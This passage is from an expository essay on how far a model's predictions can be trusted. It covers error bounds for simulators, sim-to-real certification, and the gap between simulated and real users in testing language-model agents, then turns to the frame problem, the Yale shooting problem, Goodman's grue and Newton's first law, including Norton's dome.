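In this form, the lemma doesn't help with the reservoir. If the prediction for tomorrow's level is 100 in one world and 98 in the other, the predictions don't overlap, so the one-step error is 1, the same as if the second prediction were a flood. For quantities like water levels, it makes more sense to measure how far apart the predictions are. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that the error several steps ahead then depends on how much the model's rule can stretch or shrink a gap in one step.

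The original reservoir's rule shrinks gaps by a tenth each day. Let $L_t$ be its level and $H_t$ the level of a hypothetical reservoir that loses 12 per cent a day, with both starting at 100. Subtracting one rule from the other gives

$$L_{t+1} - H_{t+1} = 0.9\,(L_t - H_t) + 0.02\,H_t.$$

Each day, nine tenths of the old gap remains, and the difference in law adds a new error of 2 per cent of the hypothetical level. The first day's error is 2. The hypothetical level never rises above 100, so no later day adds more than 2, and the gap can never exceed

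$$2\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{2}{1 - 0.9} = 20.$$

The accumulated error settles at 16.7. By then the hypothetical level has fallen to 83.3, where the new error is only 1.67 a day, and dividing that by 0.1 gives 16.7. The bound of 20 is slightly too high because it is calculated using the largest daily error for every day.

If the hypothetical reservoir has the same laws as the original but starts at 60, no new error arises, so the gap of 40 shrinks to 36 after one day and 32.4 after two.

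| Day | Gap if the start is 60 | Gap if the loss is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 36 | 2 |
| 2 | 32.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Long run | 0 | 16.7 |

From the eleventh day on, the reservoir with different laws is the less similar of the two. If the engineer can tolerate an error of 5 units, she can use the original reservoir's forecast for the 12 per cent reservoir for two days, and for the one that started at 60 from the twentieth day on. A difference in state is also easier to correct, because she can read the gauge and put 60 into her equation.

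Differences in state fade here only because the rule shrinks gaps. In a chaotic system, small gaps grow. The rule "double the number and drop any whole part", for example, turns 0.3 into 0.6 and then 0.2. Two starting points a millionth apart are more than a tenth apart after 17 steps, although they follow the same law. Aljalbout and colleagues give atmospheric turbulence as a real example, which nobody could reproduce even with a perfect model. Long-run averages can still match. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting point gives a sequence that is below 0.5 half the time, so that share can be forecast even when the twentieth number can't.

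Discounting can also limit errors. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a general bound in which the divisor $1-0.9$ becomes $1-\gamma\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ is the factor by which the rule multiplies a gap. The bound also includes a factor for adding up the rewards. Errors in the total stay bounded even if the rule stretches gaps slightly, as long as $\gamma\eta$ is below 1.

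### Certifying transfer from one-step errors

Engineers have begun to turn such bounds into guarantees. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) wanted to use a simple mathematical model to design a controller that would also work in a detailed simulator with random noise. The controller was for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles.

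They chose sample states covering the robot's whole range. For each sample and each possible command, they ran the simulator 1,000 times, for a hundredth of a second each time, and compared the average result with the model's prediction. They then fitted a function that gives an upper limit on the model's error for every state and command, with an allowance for states between the samples. They designed a controller that would succeed even if the model were wrong by that much at every step.

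They calculated a guarantee of 95.95 per cent that the robot's average path would reach the target safely. In 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point, the robot never hit anything, while a controller from their earlier method, which ignored the noise, caused 44 collisions. A similar test with a pendulum gave a guarantee of 93.8 per cent.

The guarantee is weaker than these figures suggest, because an average path can be safe when individual paths are not. If some runs hit a wall on the left and others hit a wall on the right, their average may go down the middle. The target was also another simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality.

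*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives a theorem that sets an upper limit on how much performance a driving policy loses on a real vehicle. The limit is calculated by adding up three errors: the error in dividing camera images into objects, the error in carrying out the policy's commands, and the difference between the processed images and the ones used in training. Engineers can reduce each error separately, but to use the theorem they must know how large the errors are on the real vehicle.

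### What a little data from the target can do

One objection to this approach is that its definition of "similar enough" seems to help only people who no longer need the model, if nobody can know the model's error in the target world without going there.

Some knowledge of the target is necessary, as the objection says, but brief measurements can be enough to support a long forecast. An engineer measures the hypothetical reservoir for one day and finds that her forecast is off by 2 units. If she also knows that the reservoir loses the same share of its water at every level, she can work out that her forecast will never be off by more than 20 units.

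Even without such knowledge, she can use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a statistical method for combining a little real data with many predictions, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots that handle objects. They paired each real trial with a simulation of the same set-up and ran many more simulations without a real counterpart. With $Y_i$ for the real result of trial $i$ and $f_i$ for the simulated one, $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulations, one version of their estimate is

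$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 extra simulations. In 40 paired trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 30 times in simulation and 26 times in reality. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate on the pairs by 10 percentage points, and subtracting this from 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 70 per cent. The real trials alone would give 65 per cent, but those 40 set-ups seem to have been harder than average, because the robot succeeded in only 75 per cent of them in simulation.

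The method works best when the simulator's errors are consistent. If the real and simulated results disagree in only 6 of the 40 trials, their differences have a variance of 0.14. The real results alone have a variance of 0.23, so the correction makes the estimate more precise. If they disagree in 18 trials but the totals are the same, the variance of the differences is 0.44, and the engineer would get a more precise estimate from the real results alone.

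Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials to reach similar precision, though in one case the gap was too large for the simulator to help. The saving is modest, and the more valuable result is that the interval around the estimate contains the true success rate with the stated probability, however bad the simulator is. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since used the same approach to test robots on delicate handling tasks.

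Paired trials still require running the new policy in the real world, which may be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by using records of a safe policy that is already running. Suppose the current operator opens the gate on 30 per cent of high-water days, and a new policy would open it on 60 per cent. A recorded high-water day when the operator opened the gate then counts double when estimating the new policy's results. Their method, Dejavu, uses these weights to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's expected loss, and the policy passes only if this limit is low enough.

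Dejavu can repeat the test indefinitely as new policies arrive, because each test uses only part of a fixed allowance for mistakes. In the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was supposed to stay below 10 per cent, however inaccurate the simulator. An inaccurate simulator slows the method because policies trained in it are less likely to pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 runs of each. It stayed within its safety limit and earned more reward than the other safe methods. But it needed a lot of data. In one task, where a simulated animal had to run without going too fast, it used an average of 9.57 million steps in the target environment.

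The proof also assumes that the weights never exceed a certain cap. A check that should give 1 when this is true averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on the three tasks, so the assumption failed to some extent. Capping the weights makes policies look better than they are, so these runs are encouraging but don't fully demonstrate the guarantee. The "real" environments were themselves simulations with altered settings, such as stronger motors.

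### Agents built from language models

Developers of AI agents often test them on simulated people. In τ-bench, a test of customer service for airlines and shops, one language model plays the customer and another tries to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

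Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator's resemblance to people from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The score is an equally weighted average of six measures, so it doesn't show how much a simulator's results differ between them.

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the customer, it scored 31.5 for its style of communication, compared with 87.4 for people. Yet among tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 between groups of people. For someone who wants only the success rate, GPT-4o is therefore nearly as good as another group of people, even though it imitates customers poorly.

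Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since sorting tasks by their simulated results selects for lucky and unlucky runs. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which reviews the same experiments, adds that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

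A small difference in what an agent sees can have a large effect. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents calling software tools. When the requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its settings in Chinese where the software required English.

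These studies measure the gap for language-model agents but give no guarantee about it. The method of paired trials could provide one, since Zhou and colleagues have real and simulated conversations for the same tasks. The guarantee would apply only to similar tasks and people. The participants in that study were crowd workers playing a role, who may behave differently from customers with their own money at stake.

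### Worlds that nobody can visit, and worlds that change

Nobody can use these methods to collect data from a hypothetical world. An engineer can't run 40 trials on the reservoir as it would have been with a wider outlet, but she can still put bounds on the error if she knows enough about the laws. If she can work out from the physics of outlets that the reservoir would have lost between 10 and 12 per cent a day, she knows that its long-run level would have been between 83.3 and 100.

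Where trials are possible, their results apply to the target as it was during the trials. Tangri and Calliess assume that the target's laws stay fixed, but note that many real systems change over time. If a crew widens the reservoir's outlet after the last trial, a guarantee based on the earlier data no longer applies.

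## The assumption that things stay as they are unless something changes them

An engineer who relies on last month's measurements assumes that nobody has widened the outlet since. People make assumptions like this all the time, usually without noticing. Computer scientists became aware of them in the 1960s, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to state in formal logic everything a program would need to know to predict the results of actions.

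### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes considered a plan to look up someone's number in the phone book and then dial it. They wrote an axiom for each step. Looking up a listed number gives the caller the number, and dialling it on a telephone starts a conversation if the other person is at home. They also assumed that the caller had a telephone and a phone book and that the other person was at home. They still couldn't prove that the plan would work, because the axioms didn't rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone vanish or make the other person leave home.

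McCarthy and Hayes completed their proof by adding the assumption that looking up a phone number changes neither what the caller has nor where the other person is. They considered this ad hoc, and saw that other actions and facts would need similar statements, now called frame axioms. The frame problem is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged without these axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a smaller example. Painting an object changes its colour, and moving it changes its position. Suppose someone paints an object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. These two rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object also changes its colour. Two frame axioms fix this by stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change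 its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with $M$ actions and $N$ properties needs almost $MN$ frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000.

Many of these axioms would also be false. Schubert (1990) points out in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that the other person may go out while the caller is reading the phone book. The axiom "Walking doesn't change what the robot is holding" is false if the robot can drop something as it walks.

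### The common-sense law of inertia

The proposed solution is a single general rule, the common-sense law of inertia, by which we assume that a fact continues to hold unless we know of something that changes it. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states the rule as "Generally, things remain as they were".

Ordinary logic can't express this rule, which is called the law of inertia. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but the law has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Moving a red object doesn't change its colour, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. A program that uses the law must be able to conclude that the object is still red, and withdraw that conclusion when the paint is added as a premise.

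Researchers therefore built logics in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Raymond Reiter proposed one in 1980. In the example Lifschitz uses to illustrate it in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Alice is in a room, and Bob is outside and then enters. Reiter's rule is that if someone was in the room before, we conclude that she still is, as long as that is consistent with everything else. The rule therefore lets us conclude that Alice is still there. The matching rule for people outside doesn't apply to Bob, because he is known to have entered.

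McCarthy called a fact "abnormal" with respect to an event if the event stops it from holding, and he stated that every fact persists unless it is abnormal. He then considered only the stories with as little abnormality as possible, meaning that no abnormality could be removed without adding another or breaking an axiom.

### The gun that unloads itself

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested McCarthy's idea on a case so simple that everyone knows the right answer. It became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. They used four axioms:

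1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills him, and this is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event still holds after it.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots another person. That person should die, but two different stories fit the axioms with as little abnormality as possible.

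| | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive ends with the shot | Being loaded ends during the wait |

Every story must contain some abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded, the shot kills the person, which counts as one. The expected story contains only that abnormality, so it passes the test. In the unwanted story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. That is abnormal, but the shot then does nothing, so this story also has exactly one abnormality and passes. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every story that passes, so we can't derive from the logic whether the person dies.

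Hanks and McDermott noticed that the stories come from applying the law in different directions. Someone who starts at the beginning and assumes at each step that nothing unusual happens will conclude that the gun stays loaded and the person dies. Someone who works backwards from the end will assume that the person survived, and then has to conclude that the gun wasn't loaded.

This suggests preferring stories in which abnormalities come as late as possible, a rule that Yoav Shoham was developing at the time. It gives the right answer about the shooting, but Hanks and McDermott doubted that it was right in general. If several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. The rule also gives odd answers about the past. Suppose someone loads a gun on Monday and finds it empty on Friday. The rule implies that it became empty just before he looked.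 Lewis's ranking of worlds had the same fault when it put every finger click at the stroke of midnight.

A better diagnosis is that the two stories contain the same number of surprises, but only one contains a change without a cause. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, wrote rules for when a fact is caused. Loading causes the gun to be loaded, and shooting a loaded gun causes death. A fact that held a moment ago and still holds also counts as caused, by inertia. McCain allowed only stories in which every fact has a cause. Nothing causes the gun to be unloaded after the wait, so this requirement rules out the unwanted story.

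Reiter's rule also regained credibility. Hanks and McDermott had found the same problem in his logic, but Lifschitz points out that they tested the logic with a version of McCarthy's abnormality axiom, not with the rule Reiter had proposed. By 2001, a program based on Reiter's rule was checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after parts of its control system failed.

### Listing the causes of change

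Other researchers gave up minimizing change and wrote down what can cause it. Andrew Haas suggested this in 1987, and Schubert developed it under the name "explanation closure". An explanation-closure axiom lists every action that could produce a given kind of change. If none of those actions happened, neither did the change.

In Schubert's example, a room contains a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room, and the robot picks up a box with the cat in it and carries it somewhere else. The doormat did not change colour, because it could have done so only if the man or the robot painted or dyed it, and neither did. This argument uses only ordinary logic and needs no axiom about walking or carrying. The list of actions that can change a given fact is usually short, much shorter than the list of facts that a given action leaves unchanged.

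The same method handles the shooting. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, assumes that a loaded gun stops being loaded only if someone fires it, unloads it or spins its cylinder. Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6, fires it between times 10 and 12, and does nothing else. The gun is therefore still loaded at time 10, and the victim (a turkey in this version) dies.

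In 1991 Reiter combined the causes of a fact's beginning and the causes of its ending into one statement, a successor-state axiom. A fact holds after an action if and only if the action made it hold, or it held before and the action did not end it. For a fact $F$, an action $a$ and a state $s$,

$$F(\text{result}(a,s)) \iff \text{Starts}_F(a,s) \,\lor\, \bigl(F(s) \land \neg\,\text{Ends}_F(a,s)\bigr),$$

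where $\text{result}(a,s)$ is the state that follows when someone does $a$ in $s$.

Take a room with a door and a light. Someone can open the door, shut it, or flip the light switch, which turns the light on if it is off and off if it is on. The axioms are

$$\text{Open}(\text{result}(a,s)) \iff a = \text{open} \,\lor\, \bigl(\text{Open}(s) \land a \neq \text{shut}\bigr),$$

$$\text{On}(\text{result}(a,s)) \iff \bigl(a = \text{flip} \land \neg\text{On}(s)\bigr) \,\lor\, \bigl(\text{On}(s) \land a \neq \text{flip}\bigr).$$

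Suppose the door starts shut and the light off. Someone opens the door, flips the switch and shuts the door again.

| Action | Door | Light |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Shut | Off |
| Open the door | Open: the action made it so | Off: it was off, and nobody flipped the switch |
| Flip the switch | Open: it was open, and nobody shut it | On: the action made it so |
| Shut the door | Shut: the action ended its being open | On: it was on, and nobody flipped the switch |

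The axioms imply that flipping the switch doesn't affect the door, so this doesn't need its own axiom. Each property needs one axiom, so a world with 1,000 properties needs 1,000 axioms instead of nearly 100,000. But an axiom gets longer if many actions affect its property.

### When the list is incomplete

The "only if" half of a successor-state axiom is true only when the list of causes is complete. If a draught blows the door shut and draughts aren't on the list, the axiom still implies that the door is open. Brachman and Levesque (2005) count this as a limitation of the basic version of the theory, which cannot represent hidden actions from outside.

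Indirect effects are easy to leave out. If the light is in a cupboard and comes on when the door opens, opening the door belongs on the light's list as well. In a complicated machine, one switch may affect dozens of things through a chain of valves and wires. Lifschitz says the Space Shuttle program used Reiter's older rule because its programmers could then describe each switch's direct effects and let the program derive the rest.

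People sometimes know what a change requires but can't state exactly when it will happen. A dropped cup, for example, may or may not break, depending on how fragile it is. Schubert can assert that a cup breaks only if the robot drops it, without asserting that a dropped cup always breaks. If the robot drops the cup, his axioms leave open whether it breaks. In a logic that minimizes change, it would follow that the cup is intact, and even that it wasn't fragile.

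That kind of overconfidence could be dangerous. In another of Schubert's examples, a robot wants to stand next to one window but not next to the window beside it. It starts next to neither. The law of inertia implies that the robot will still not be next to the second window after it walks to the first, but whether that is true depends on exactly where it stops. Schubert asks anyone who finds the assumption harmless to imagine a sniper across the street with a clear view through the second window.

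The list of what could cause a change is also useful only with a complete list of what actually happened. Schubert thinks we can have one without being omniscient. Someone in the room can often see everything relevant that happens there. A reader can rely on a storyteller to mention it if Joe unloads the gun. People carrying out a plan can make their list complete by keeping others away. None of this gives certainty. If a prankster hiding in the closet repainted the wall while your back was turned, you will have to correct your list when you see the wall.

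Schubert shows how much we rely on the completeness assumption by adding one sentence to the shooting story: "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place." The sentence would be true whatever happened, but anyone who hears it becomes less sure that the gun was still loaded.

### Facts that change by themselves

Some facts change even though nobody acts and nothing unusual happens. If the reservoir stands at 60 today and the operator leaves the gate alone, it will stand at 64 tomorrow, but the law of inertia predicts 60.

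The event calculus, a logic that records which events start and end which facts at which times, deals with this by releasing facts from inertia. Once an event releases a fact, the logic no longer presumes that the fact persists, and its value stays open unless another rule determines it. Mueller (2014), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, observes that a falling object continues to fall until it hits something. Dropping a book can therefore release its height from inertia, while the fact that it is falling remains subject to inertia until the book lands. A formula for falling bodies then gives the height at each moment.

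A modeller can do the same for the reservoir by releasing the water level from the law of inertia and keeping the inflow and the outlet under it. The law then applies only to the reservoir's mechanisms, and the equation gives its state, the water level, for each day.

Erik Sandewall used a similar device for actions that take time. While an action is under way, it can "occlude" the facts it may affect, so that they are no longer presumed to persist. Schubert's view is broader: a state may already be headed for change whatever anyone does. For example, the sun will have risen by eight o'clock, and we don't need to list an action to explain it. All of these methods require the modeller to know beforehand which facts will not persist by themselves.

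### Which facts count

The predictions of the law of inertia also depend on how people describe the world. A note filed with *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* gives the example of a ball rolling along a circular track that comes to an end. The law predicts that the ball will keep circling if it was described as "moving in a circle", but that it will go straight, as physics also predicts, if it was described as "moving in a certain direction at a certain speed".

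Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows that the difficulty is general. Suppose a thing is grue before midnight tonight if it is green, and after midnight if it is blue. An emerald in a drawer is now both green and grue. If it stays green, it stops being grue at midnight, and if it stays grue, it turns blue. The law of inertia can't hold for both properties, and it gives no reason to choose green.

The obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" mentions a time and "green" doesn't. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue before midnight or green after it. Someone who grew up with these two words would define "green" as "grue before midnight and bleen afterwards", and would make the same objection to "green".

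Jerry Fodor used a similar example to challenge the usual justification for the law, which is that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Whether most things stay the same therefore depends on whether becoming a fridgeon counts as a change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that fridgeons cause no trouble for logic, since a single line can state how the fridge affects them. Fodor asked what entitles anyone to leave them out. Part of an answer comes from Schubert's distinction between facts that actions affect directly and facts defined in terms of those. Anyone who keeps track of the fridge can work out which particles are fridgeons, so there is no reason to count them as further changes. This doesn't help with grue, because green and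 blue can be defined in terms of grue and bleen, and vice versa.

Having a definite question in mind doesn't always help either, though it did with Goodman's objections to similarity. Suppose an outlet is "tenthish" if it loses a tenth of the water a day until Tuesday and a fifth a day from then on. The engineer wants to know Wednesday's water level, which depends on whether the outlet stays the same width or stays tenthish. She will say that an outlet doesn't get wider without a crew. She is right, but she is relying on a view about which changes need a cause, and Goodman could ask why a tenthish outlet doesn't need a crew to stop being tenthish. Schubert says that Fodor seems to want a proof that the right vocabulary exists and a procedure for finding it, while most AI researchers are content with something more practical. The engineer can be too, because people have long made successful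 predictions with her vocabulary, though this doesn't refute Goodman.

In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the philosopher John Pollock found that an ordinary "or" causes the same trouble as invented words. Suppose you see at noon that the light is on. It follows that the light is on or the door is open. At one o'clock you see that the light is off. If you assume that "the light is on or the door is open" is still true, you must conclude that the door is now open, even though you have never looked at it. Pollock therefore applied the presumption of persistence only to properties he called temporally projectible, a class that excludes most "or" statements. He admitted that he had no theory of which properties belong to it, and said that other researchers had the same problem and had overlooked it.

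### How long to go on assuming

Pollock also asked why anyone should presume persistence at all. He imagined a robot that has to compare two meters but can look at only one at a time. When it turns to the second meter, it needs a reason to think that the first still shows what it showed a moment ago. The robot can't learn from experience alone that meter readings are stable, because it would have to look at the same meter twice and know that it is the same one. It recognises the meter by its visible properties, and if those changed wildly from moment to moment, it couldn't recognise anything. So a robot, or a person, has to start by presuming that most visible properties are fairly stable. Experience can then show which are more stable than others.

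The presumption should get weaker with time. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a fact which holds now will still hold one step later, and suppose that its absence is equally persistent. If $p_n$ is the probability that the fact holds after $n$ steps, then

$$p_{n+1} = \rho\,p_n + (1-\rho)(1-p_n).$$

The first term covers the case where the fact held and continued, and the second the case where it had stopped and started again. Each step multiplies the gap between $p_n$ and one half by $2\rho - 1$, so a fact that certainly holds at the start has probability

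$$p_n = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(2\rho-1)^n.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, this probability is 0.99 after one step, about 0.91 after ten, and about 0.57 after a hundred. Pollock took $(2\rho-1)^n$ as the strength of the reason for believing that the fact still holds. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0, where the old observation leaves the fact as likely to be false as true.

This fading solves a puzzle about conflicting observations. Suppose an object called Fred looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30, and we want to know its colour at time 50. If persistence were equally strong over any interval, "it was red, so it is still red" and "it was blue, so it is still blue" would cancel out. Pollock's program sets $\rho$ to 0.999, a value he chose arbitrarily. The older observation then has a strength of roughly 0.9 and the newer one 0.96, so the program concludes that Fred is blue.

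The formula approaches one half only because it treats the fact and its absence as equally persistent. Often they aren't. A gun left in a drawer for thirty years is more likely to be unloaded than loaded, and a dead turkey will not come back to life. Pollock allowed for this by letting known frequencies override the default. If a loaded gun has a 1 per cent chance of being unloaded each month and nobody ever reloads it, the probability that it is still loaded after $n$ months is $0.99^n$. This is about 89 per cent after a year and 3 per cent after thirty years, which fits Hanks and McDermott's remark about a long wait.

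The engineer can treat her outlet in the same way. If the chance that a crew alters it is 1 in 1,000 each day, and nobody ever restores it, she can be 97 per cent sure that last month's measurement still holds, but only 69 per cent sure that last year's does.

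## Four meanings of "nothing impacts it"

There is a short argument against the standard that a world stays the same as long as nothing impacts it. Many people would accept this standard, much as the engineer assumes that her outlet stays the same until something happens to it.

1. The world includes everything.
2. Only something outside a thing can impact it.
3. So nothing impacts the world.
4. But the world changes.
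5. So a thing can fail to stay the same even though nothing impacts it.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the others, so anyone who wants to keep the standard has to reject 1, 2 or 4.

The claim that the world includes everything is hard to reject because it is a definition. Theists may object that God made the world and is not part of it. They can use "world" to mean only created things, and in that sense something outside the world may be acting on it all the time.

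The claim that the world changes is doubtful only if "world" means a complete course of events. That course includes every change that ever happens, so it can't itself change, just as a finished film doesn't change while people watch it. But in that sense every world stays the same whatever happens in it, so the standard is useless.

The second premise is the weakest. People bite their own tongues, and a tumour can kill the body it belongs to. If a part can impact the whole, we can say that the world changes because its parts act on one another, and that it would stay the same if they stopped.

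However, gravity acts between all bodies, so the parts of our world never stop acting on one another, and the standard would never apply to it. The reply is also wrong about some simpler worlds. Suppose a world contains only two particles, which are moving apart and exert no force on each other. The distance between them grows, so the world's state changes even though neither particle acts on the other.

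The argument's conclusion therefore holds, but only for states. The two particles obey the same laws throughout and stay on the course they were already following. The argument also relies on an undefined term, "impact".

### What each reading secures

"Nothing impacts it" can have four meanings, and each makes sense once the speaker fills in the details. The table shows what follows from each. A thing keeps the same course if it continues as it was already going to.

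| "Nothing impacts it" means | Same state? | Same course? | Same laws? | What holds by definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside it acts on it | Not in general | Only if its laws allow just one course | Basic laws, but not every mechanism | Nothing outside a whole world acts on it |
| No event on a given list occurs | Only if the list covers everything that could change it | Only if the list covers everything that could divert it | Only if the list covers everything that could change them | It stays the same, if the list is simply "any change" |
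| A named agent does not act | No | Only if nothing else diverts it | No, since others can change them | No action by the agent changed it |
| Nothing alters what would otherwise have happened | No | Yes, if there is a fact about what would have happened | Only if they were going to stay the same | It follows the course it would have followed |

### When nothing acts from outside

A reservoir can stay at 100 even while a river impacts it. The level holds only because the river keeps flowing in, and it would fall if we isolated the reservoir from the river. We could keep it at 100 by also shutting the outlet, but that would be an impact too.

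Isolation doesn't keep the reservoir's mechanisms the same either, because water flowing through the outlet can gradually widen it without a crew. The laws of a whole world are less vulnerable to change, because if one seemed to change, physicists would look for a deeper law that explained why.

An isolated atom is a harder case than the reservoir because it can change without anything from outside. A tritium atom, a radioactive form of hydrogen, may decay into helium at any time, even alone in empty space. The force responsible is inside the nucleus, so someone could say that the atom's parts act on each other. But that force is always present, and on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing happens just beforehand to trigger the decay. One of two identical atoms may decay today and the other a century from now.

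Isolation therefore doesn't keep the atom in the same state or fix its course in advance, though the law that gives its chance of decaying stays the same. In deterministic versions of quantum mechanics, which some physicists prefer, hidden details determine when the atom will decay. If one of those versions is right, the atom's course is fixed in advance, but it still turns into helium.

### What Newton's first law keeps the same

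In physics, Newton's first law describes what happens when nothing acts on a body. The University of Central Florida textbook *Newton's Laws of Motion* gives the usual version: a body at rest stays at rest, and a moving body keeps the same velocity, unless a net external force acts on it. Velocity includes both speed and direction. A spacecraft coasting at 10 kilometres a second keeps the same velocity, so its position changes by 36,000 kilometres every hour.

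Which feature persists depends on the theory. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, notes that in Aristotle's physics a body comes to rest unless something keeps it moving. In Newton's, it keeps whatever velocity it has. The note filed with *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* mentions a car that keeps circling while its driver holds the wheel turned. The road pushes the tyres sideways the whole time, and on ice the car would slide straight on. Like the reservoir's steady level, the car's circular motion continues only because something outside keeps acting on it.

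Philosophers and physicists disagree about what kind of statement the first law is. It describes bodies free of forces, but gravity reaches every body, so no such body exists. Scientific American asked why anyone would make a law about something that doesn't exist. One answer is that the law defines "no net force" as constant velocity. The physicist Arthur Eddington joked that, according to the law, a body keeps moving uniformly except when it doesn't. If the law is only a definition, nothing could refute it, because whenever a body sped up, we would say that a force had acted.

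The first law isn't enough on its own, because other laws specify where forces come from. In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, Maudlin imagines a Newtonian world where particles exert forces only within an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) of each other. Particle P is at rest and then starts to move, and only particle Q has come that close. We can conclude that Q set P moving. If nothing had come that close, P's movement would have shown that we were wrong about that world's laws. We could still keep the first law by inventing a new force, but we would have to say what produces it and where else we should expect to find it.

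Hoek (2021), in *Forced Changes Only*, argues that the puzzle about force-free bodies comes from a misreading, which he traces to a faulty English translation of 1729. Newton wrote that every body keeps its state of motion "except insofar as" forces compel it to change. Hoek takes this to apply to all bodies and to mean that every change in a body's motion is due to forces. One of Newton's examples, a spinning top, supports this reading. The top's parts pull one another around in circles, so they are never free of forces, but Newton says the top keeps spinning except insofar as the air slows it.

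On Hoek's reading, the law applies whenever something speeds up, slows down or turns. It also rules out random swerves, such as those the Roman poet Lucretius attributed to atoms, even in bodies that forces are already acting on. This makes it more useful than a rule about what happens when nothing acts. We can use it to say how much of a change each force accounts for, even when many act at once.

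### A ball that starts to move by itself

The two particles that drift apart were already moving, so a defender of the standard might limit the claim to worlds where everything is at rest and no part acts on any other. In *The Dome*, Norton (2008) describes a case in which Newton's laws don't guarantee that even such a world stays the same.

A ball, which Norton treats as a point of unit mass, is at rest exactly at the top of a rigid, frictionless dome. At a distance $r$ from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height

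$$h = \frac{2}{3g}\,r^{3/2},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The force that pulls the ball along the surface is $g$ times the slope $dh/dr$, which works out to $\sqrt{r}$. In suitable units, Newton's second law then gives

$$\frac{d^2 r}{dt^2} = \sqrt{r}.$$

At the top, $r$ is 0, so there is no net force, and the ball may stay there forever. But the equation also has another solution for every time $T$:

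$$r(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for } t \le T, \\[4pt] \dfrac{(t-T)^4}{144} & \text{for } t \ge T. \end{cases}$$

The first derivative of $(t-T)^4/144$ is $(t-T)^3/36$, and the second derivative, the acceleration, is $(t-T)^2/12$. The square root of $(t-T)^4/144$ is also $(t-T)^2/12$, so the two sides of the equation agree. Six seconds after $T$, for example, the ball is 9 units from the top and its acceleration is 3, the square root of 9.

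So the ball may sit still for any length of time and then slide off in any direction without a cause. Norton argues that this doesn't break Newton's first law. At time $T$, the net force and the acceleration are both zero, and at every later moment both are greater than zero. There is no first moment of acceleration in which to look for a cause, because $T$ is the last moment when the ball is not accelerating.
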